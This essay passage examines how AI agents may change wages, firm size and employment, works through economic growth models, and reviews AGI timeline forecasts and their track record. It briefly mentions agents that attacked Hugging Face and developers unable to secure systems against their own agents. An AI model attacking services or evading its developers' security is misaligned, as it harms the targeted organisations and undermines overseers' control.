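| **Average human competence** | Minimal AGI: wages fall, but firms keep their size | Supercooperative AI: a few huge AI-only firms take over large, standardized markets |
| **Superhuman competence** | Supercompetent AI: firms produce more with fewer people | Superintelligence: AI has both advantages |

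The model behind the essay, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), includes an example of minimal AGI in which firms made up only of AI prefer about seven copies. Specialists' wages fall 30%, from 4.15 to 2.90, and coordinators' wages fall 46%, from 2.41 to 1.30. Employment doesn't fall, because AI expands output and lowers the price of that output. Raising competence far above human level makes each copy more productive, but the AI firms' preferred size grows only when coordination improves.

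A simpler formula than the paper's shows how this can happen. Suppose each copy has competence *q* and would produce more in a larger team, but every added member also causes some loss from misunderstandings. If each member preserves a fraction *c* of the team's output, then

output per copy = *q* × *n* × *c*^*n*

where *n* is the number of copies. With *c* at 0.87, output per copy is highest in a team of seven. Doubling *q* doubles the output of a team of any size, so seven is still best. Raising *c* to 0.95 moves the best size to about 20, and raising it to 0.99 moves it to about 100. Small improvements in coordination therefore matter more and more as it approaches perfection.

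In the essay, the change can be sudden because firms compare costs. They hire a human coordinator as long as that is cheaper than letting agents coordinate themselves. Once the agents become cheaper, many firms have reason to switch at about the same time. Tests of one agent working alone, such as GDPval, could miss this change because they don't measure how well agents hand work to each other.

Agents don't seem to have reached this threshold. Infobae reports that OpenAI ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours on an open mathematics problem, and that its researcher Noam Brown would not attribute even 10% of the credit to the number of agents. He said they were hard to coordinate and tended to go their own way. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated better, but they had immediate feedback on whether they had succeeded. A business has to choose its goals and settle conflicts between them,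 often without such feedback.

If AI lowers pay before it removes jobs, as the model suggests, stable employment is weak evidence that AI has had no effect. Infobae reports an Anthropic survey that is consistent with this. Only 2 of 58 US client companies had cut any of their own jobs because of AI, but about two-thirds had slowed hiring.

But the model calculates only where wages and firm sizes settle, not how many years firms take to get there. The researchers say that their scenarios are not forecasts. Google DeepMind also belongs to a company that sells AI.

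### Why an automatable occupation may keep its workers

Even a firm that could automate a job may have reasons not to. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) sorts 921 US occupations, which cover 148 million jobs, by whether they face automation, reorganization, growth or little change. Whether AI can do a meaningful share of an occupation's tasks is only the first of the three questions it uses to sort them.

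An occupation may survive because customers want human contact, an institution requires someone to be accountable, or the work involves physical presence. These reasons protect some workers better than others. If the law requires a qualified person to sign the accounts, for example, accountancy would survive, but with far fewer people, because one accountant might sign for a hundred firms whose books agents keep.

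These requirements also differ between countries. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Mapping Europe's AI Workforce Opportunity* extended the framework to the European Union. It noted that AI can cross borders quickly, but that licensing systems and local institutions affect how jobs change. An agent could therefore replace workers in one country and assist workers in the same job in another.

The other reason is demand. Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that automating a task completely can lead to more hiring or to layoffs, depending partly on how strongly customers respond to lower prices (the price elasticity of demand).

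Suppose an agent that costs almost nothing halves the human hours an accounting practice needs for each set of accounts, and the practice halves its price. If the price elasticity of demand is *e*, customers order 2^*e* times as many sets of accounts, so total human work changes by a factor of ½ × 2^*e*.

| Price elasticity of demand | Accounts ordered | Human hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 41% | down 29% |
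| 1 | up 100% | unchanged |
| 1.5 | up 183% | up 41% |

Demand for ordinary bookkeeping probably has low elasticity, since a firm needs only one set of books however cheap they are. Some firms might pay for more financial advice instead. Imas told Patel that economists lack data on these elasticities, so we can't settle this with existing figures.

Extra demand protects jobs only while people still do part of the work. If the agent reduces the human hours in each set of accounts to zero, more orders create no work for the bookkeeper. The bookkeeper would then need an employer who specifically wants a person, or a different kind of work. The effect on employment therefore depends heavily on whether agents can do a whole job or only some of its tasks.

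### How bottlenecks limit the economic effect

Automating every remote job would still leave on-site work for people. How much the economy could grow depends on how easily extra remote work can make up for scarce on-site work.

Matthew Barnett, in an analysis for Epoch AI, uses a constant-elasticity production function to estimate this. If *R* is remote labour, *N* is on-site labour and both start at 1, total output is

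*Y* = (*αR*^ρ + (1 − *α*)*N*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The weight *α* is remote work's initial share of output, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work.

Suppose remote work accounts for one third of output and σ is 0.5. Then ρ is −1, and the formula becomes

*Y* = 1 / (⅓/*R* + ⅔/*N*)

Doubling remote labour raises output by 20%. As *R* grows without limit, ⅓/*R* approaches zero and output approaches 1/(⅔), or 1.5. Unlimited remote labour therefore raises output by at most 50% if on-site labour stays the same.

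| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the remote labour | Output with 100 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 38 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 16 | none |

Output has no ceiling if the elasticity, σ, is above 1. If σ is below 1, there is always a ceiling, but it can be very high when σ is close to 1.

A low elasticity would also slow demand for agents. With σ at 0.5 and ten times the original remote labour, an extra hour of it would be worth only 2% of its original value. On-site workers would gain because they would be scarce. As remote labour grew without limit, their wage in the formula would approach 2.25 times its original level.

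#### Barnett's numbers

Barnett had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, classify every task in a US government database of occupations. It classified 34% of the tasks as ones people could do remotely. Only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks classified this way. By this count, automating remote work would usually replace part of a job rather than all of it.

He tried elasticities of 0.5 and 10. The low value comes from studies of how readily people substitute between food and other goods. He chose the high one partly because the US economy shrank by only about 9% in early 2020, when roughly a third of workers began working remotely. He also considered a review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled and unskilled workers can replace each other, which suggested a value of about 4.

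Barnett assumed that about half of displaced remote workers would move to on-site jobs, increasing on-site labour by 26%, and that remote labour would grow 100- to 1,000-fold. In his pessimistic case, the economy roughly doubles. Putting his numbers into the formula gives 1.9 times the original output, with a little over 40% of the gain coming from people who change jobs. In his optimistic case, the economy grows more than tenfold. The formula gives about 31-fold growth with 100 times the remote labour and about 300-fold with 1,000 times.

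Barnett considers tenfold growth probable, but his evidence for the high elasticity is weak. In the pandemic, workers moved the tasks that were easiest to do from home, so we can infer little from this about the tasks they couldn't move. Government spending also supported the economy. And a doctor who sees a patient by video is still doing a doctor's job. The pandemic mostly tested whether people could do the same work from somewhere else, not whether a hundred times as much desk work could make up for a shortage of nurses or builders.

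Substitution may also get harder as remote labour grows. When a boiler breaks, an agent can diagnose the fault over video, order the part and book the plumber. This saves a visit, so the first few hours of extra remote work can replace some of the plumber's time, but another thousand hours can't do the physical repair. A single fixed value of σ can't describe both situations, and economists have measured σ only for much smaller changes than the ones Barnett considers.

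His pessimistic case isn't a firm lower limit either. If σ were 0.25, as Demirer and colleagues estimated for AI and human effort in programming, the ceiling in the one-third example would be only 14% above the starting level. But the ceiling could also be higher, because *α* should be a share of output and 34% is a share of tasks. Dingel and Neiman found that remote jobs account for 46% of US wages, and using that figure would raise the ceiling at σ = 0.5 from about 52% to 85%, before anyone changes jobs.

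Economic growth also depends on how quickly firms adopt agents and people find other work. An economy that doubles in ten years grows about 7% a year, and one that increases tenfold grows about 26% a year. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes the search for new jobs in its model. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows 15% a year, but nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

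These ceilings apply only while people are needed for on-site work. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers a later economy in which computing power can do all economically valuable work. He argues that it would eventually automate every task essential to growth and leave people only some of the work that growth does not depend on. Reaching that point would require robots, so even very good AI remote workers would not remove the on-site bottleneck by themselves.

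## What experts, forecasters and developers predict

Economic models like these start from an assumption about what AI can do, so they can't predict when it will be able to do it. Forecasters estimate that date by weighing the trends, tests and employment figures. Their estimates for AGI, or something close to it, range from 2027 to 2098.

### The main forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute has run a regular panel called LEAP since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its founding report, describes 339 experts and a group of superforecasters, people who did very well in forecasting tournaments on geopolitical events. The panel answered questions about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

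AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group invited 19,874 of them, got 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The results came out in September 2026, but the respondents answered in December 2024, eight months before GPT-5 was released.

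The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, forecasts when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It calls this milestone the automated coder. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave mid-2028 as Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) gives mid-2030 for his colleague Eli Lifland. In August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier.

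On the forecasting site Metaculus, about 1,800 people had answered a question on "weakly general AI" by late July 2026, and about 1,900 had answered a harder one on the first general AI system. Manifold, where people bet play money, has the most direct question of all, Manifold's *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?*

Developers give earlier dates. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this an "internal goal" in October 2025 and said the company might fail to meet it, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

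The investor Nathan Benaich predicts "AGI 2027" in his *State of AI Report 2026*. Jason Lee (2026) objects in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that Benaich doesn't define AGI, so nobody will know in a year how to grade the prediction.

| Forecast | Made | Event | Date or chance | Would it be an AI remote worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | Very probably, and better than most professionals |
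| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 | The same |
| AI Impacts, via Portfolio | December 2024 | AI can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | Yes, and physical work too |
| AI Impacts, via Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 | Yes, and physical jobs too |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | No |
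| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | Not necessarily |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Only in programming |
| Lifland, via AI Productivity | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | Only in programming |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) | Only in AI research |
| Hassabis, via Free Press Journal | October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | Probably |
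| Benaich, via Lee | October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 | Unknown |
| Manifold traders | September 2024 | A drop-in remote worker exists by late December 2027 | 54% | Yes |

### How much of the disagreement comes from definitions

Only the Manifold question asks specifically about an AI remote worker, and the probability in the table is too old to show what traders think in late 2026. Even that question is open to interpretation. A system that one company uses only internally would count. If Aschenbrenner gives a verdict, it decides how the question resolves, and a trader at about 60% would have lowered the estimate to about 50% if somebody else were the judge. Another trader expected that firms would have to write detailed files describing each job and give the model far more feedback than a new employee needs, and concluded that this wouldn't be "drop-in".

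AI will probably become able to do most remote jobs between the arrival of an automated coder and that of the panel's AGI, which are forecast about two decades apart. An automated coder would take over one remote occupation, and an unusually well-documented one. The panel's AGI would have to outperform nine in ten professionals in every desk occupation, so agents could be keeping most small firms' books years before it arrives.

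Forecast dates can vary widely depending on which event forecasters are asked about, even when the forecasters are similar people. AI Impacts' dates for AI that can do every task and AI that can do every occupation are 56 years apart, though an occupation consists of tasks, so an AI that could do every task could do every occupation. AI Impacts asks different participants each question, so the gap doesn't mean that anyone contradicted themselves. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. One possible reason is that people who picture a whole job think of things that a list of its tasks leaves out, such as being responsible for the accounts.

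The panel's answers have a similar gap. Its median expert expects AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, but doesn't expect AGI until two decades later.

However, Hassabis and the panel disagree because they expect AI to improve at different speeds, not because they define AGI differently. He has proposed testing for AGI by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. That is harder than anything in the panel's definition, yet he expects AGI about 20 years before the panel's median.

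### What a conditional median means

The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that most panellists will agree AGI exists before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Under that assumption, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60%.

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
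|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5%, around 2057 or 2058. This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions may not combine into any one person's view. The same calculation implies that the panel's experts put the chance of a very demanding kind of AGI by 2039 at about one in five, which is more useful for a forecast about the 2030s.

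Since August, the AI Futures Project's dates have rested on a different assumption, that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. On that assumption, Brendan Halstead, the update's third author, gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. A 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to push the milestone past that date would reduce the overall chance to 0.7 × 60%, or 42%. The 30% is invented, but after the training pauses of 2026 the chance of such a slowdown shouldn't be zero.

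### Wording and arithmetic

Researchers can ask about the same milestone in two ways. In what AI Impacts calls the fixed-years framing, respondents give the chance of reaching it by a certain year. In the fixed-probabilities framing, they name the year when the chance reaches a certain level, such as 50%. The answers should agree, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that different framings produce substantially different results.

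Each AI Impacts respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that an analyst has to fit a curve to each respondent's three pairs and combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. Suppose three researchers put the chance of some milestone by 2040 at 90%, 40% and 10%. The mean is 47% and the median is 40%, so the headline year depends on which one the analyst chooses.

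The LEAP survey has also had a wording problem. It asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, pick each of three scenarios as the best match for what had happened. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a forum post, objects to reading the answers as probabilities. A forecaster who was certain that 2030 would fall exactly between two scenarios might answer 50% for each, expecting the panel to split evenly. The AGI question avoids this mistake by asking how likely a majority is to agree. But the date is still the date of an agreement, which could come some time after the system does.

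### Who answers and what they have to gain

Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its survey didn't reply. AI Impacts also thinks that people at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where it finds researchers to invite. This matters because company and university researchers have different views. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) drew on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth. But people who choose to work on AI may be more optimistic about it than outsiders, so the overall direction of the bias is unclear.

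A small poll shows how much the sample and the definition of AGI can together affect the results. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said it already exists and another 43.7% expected it within five years. Yet 52.4% also said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Since the first two groups make up 66% of the sample, at least 18% of all respondents must also have said a breakthrough is needed, either expecting it soon or believing that it has already happened.

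Metaculus forecasters choose to take part, and 80,000 Hours thinks they are unusually interested in AI. When 33 superforecasters used the same definition of AGI in 2022, their median forecast was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, though they answered before ChatGPT was released.

Developers and investors like Benaich have a financial interest in early dates. Hassabis has another motive. According to Tom's Guide, he has acknowledged that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments and the public take AI more seriously. The members of the AI Futures Project have publicly moved their dates back, even though being known for a scenario with 2027 in its title could make them reluctant to do so. They also publish the numbers behind their forecasts, so a reader who disagrees with one of those numbers can work out how changing it would affect the forecast.

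### Predictions that agents would soon be at work

In January 2025 Altman wrote that the first AI agents may "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from AI Forecast Ledger, a small site that scores well-known predictions, marks this as a miss. That is fair if joining the workforce means holding a job, since no AI agent held one in 2025. The prediction about output was closer to correct, as agents had considerably raised programmers' output by April 2026 at the software company that He and colleagues studied. Altman's use of "may" also makes his prediction hard to prove wrong, and therefore not very useful as a forecast.

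Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, told Axios in April 2025 that virtual employees with their own memories, roles, accounts and passwords would begin to appear on company networks within a year. Claude Tag arrived in June 2026, about two months late, and came close to what he described, except that One Useful Thing's team found its role unclear.

The ledger also marks as a miss Amodei's March 2025 forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic itself reported over 80% in May 2026. The company of He and colleagues had reached about 90% by April 2026, 13 months after the forecast.

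This fits a rule of thumb from Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He finds that things company leaders expected in six months generally took six to 18 months. OpenAI's March 2028 target was 18 months away in September 2026, so the same proportion would give a date between March 2028 and early 2031. However, a target isn't quite a prediction, and nobody has tested the rule on forecasts that long.

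### How *AI 2027* has done

The scenario's self-assessment estimates that AI has progressed at 70–90% of the pace described, depending on which measures are included and how they are combined.

The largest AI company's revenue grew faster than in the scenario. Todd compares the projected $38 billion a year for September 2026 with about $65 billion at Anthropic. The section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", also held up well. The mid-2026 section did not, because China hadn't merged its AI projects into a single national effort. The authors also think the leading developers haven't reached the predicted level of security, because OpenAI and Anthropic can't yet secure their systems against their own agents. The scenario describes the job market for junior programmers in late 2026 as "in turmoil", but the payroll evidence shows only fewer openings for beginners.

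The overall percentage is less reliable than it appears. The authors dropped some older predictions from the calculation. They also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers at the start of the scenario, which changes how much progress there appears to have been since then.

In AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview, Lifland says the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the authors started writing. By publication, 2027 was only their most likely single year, though people often treat it as the date they would have bet on. Someone can give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will more likely than not arrive after 2030, because the probabilities of the later years add up.

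### When panels were too slow

Panels have mostly made the opposite mistake from developers. The maths olympiad figures in this table come from the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), and the horizon figures come from its 2026 survey. The rest are from Todd, who sat on the panel and includes his own wrong forecasts.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | It did in July 2025 |
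| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd 23%, well above the panel's average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Year when AI solves a major unsolved maths problem | AI researchers about 2054 | OpenAI claimed one in September 2026, still unverified |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
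| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters 4% | 5.7% |

The time-horizon forecast was the quickest to prove wrong. The horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and 18 days later METR published a value that nearly matched what the panel expected for the end of the year. The experts' date of 2030 for an eight-hour horizon also looks too late. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes only 1.4 more doublings, which would come by early 2027 even at the old seven-month pace. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also concludes, from other benchmarks, that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

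The panel's 2050 forecast is not necessarily wrong by a similar margin. The largest errors were on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. The forecast about actual work was off by less than two percentage points, and most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. Todd thinks nearly everyone underestimated AI, but his median revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 was too optimistic.

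The ledger and Todd reach opposite conclusions partly because they score different kinds of predictions. The ledger covers the most prominent ones, which tend to be bold claims about jobs and deployment, while Todd mostly scores panels' answers to questions about tests. Both records are consistent with agents improving at tasks faster than forecasters expected, but being slower to work as employees than developers hoped.

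### Why the dates moved both ways

The AI Futures Project's forecasts show the reversal most clearly. In January 2026 its members moved their dates later. The Irish Examiner reported that they expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034, and quoted Kokotajlo as saying that events were running "somewhat slower" than the scenario. His own median for the automated coder was then late 2029, but three months later he had moved it about a year and a half earlier. By then the group estimated that METR's time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

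In August the authors changed their method, because they couldn't agree what time horizon an automated coder would need. They now give most weight to coding uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. In the simplest version of the model, uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Here *u* is today's uplift and *U* is the uplift at which AI could replace the programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that *u* is 2, *U* is 20 and the doubling time is five months. That gives log₂ 19, or 4.2, doublings, which take 21 months and lead to the spring of 2028.

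The least reliable number is today's uplift. Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at 4 in an April survey, while METR measured 1.04 to 1.2 in a study and warned that this was probably too low. Using 1.2 in the formula gives a date of spring 2029, and using 1.04 gives spring 2030. If uplift keeps doubling every five months, even this very large disagreement about how much AI helps now moves the date by only two years.

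Kokotajlo finds it striking that he got nearly the same date from uplift, revenue and time horizons. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate forecasters, because he guessed the inputs to all three estimates and based his doubling time partly on the opinions of Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. Lifland still adds time for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He did the same with the group's earlier model, which gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone. He said 2030, and he now thinks that was the better forecast.

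Other predictions have mostly moved earlier. AI Impacts' date for AI that can do every task went from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Hassabis said five to ten years in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and 2028 or 2029 in October, though Free Press Journal warns that outlets report his earlier figures differently. Tom's Guide attributes part of his growing confidence to progress with agents.

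The LEAP panel's forecasts have changed much less. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, experts raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 means a technology as important as electricity. Superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89.

Todd explains his own errors in more detail than most. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the fast and slow trends, but the fast trend continued. He also misjudged how scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a model that goes from 2% to 4% on a test has doubled its score, and a step of the same size from 10% takes it to 20%, not 12%.

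Most of these forecasters watch the same few measures, so they tend to revise their forecasts together when a new AI model comes out, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They may soon revise their forecasts again. In August, the AI Futures Project's forecasting model started from an Epoch Capabilities Index of 161, rising by 15 points a year. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported a score of 173.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, a gain of 12 points in about three months, when the forecasting model implied about 4. A single strong release can score well above the trend, and Epoch sometimes revises the index, but if the gap lasts, the project's method will give earlier dates again.
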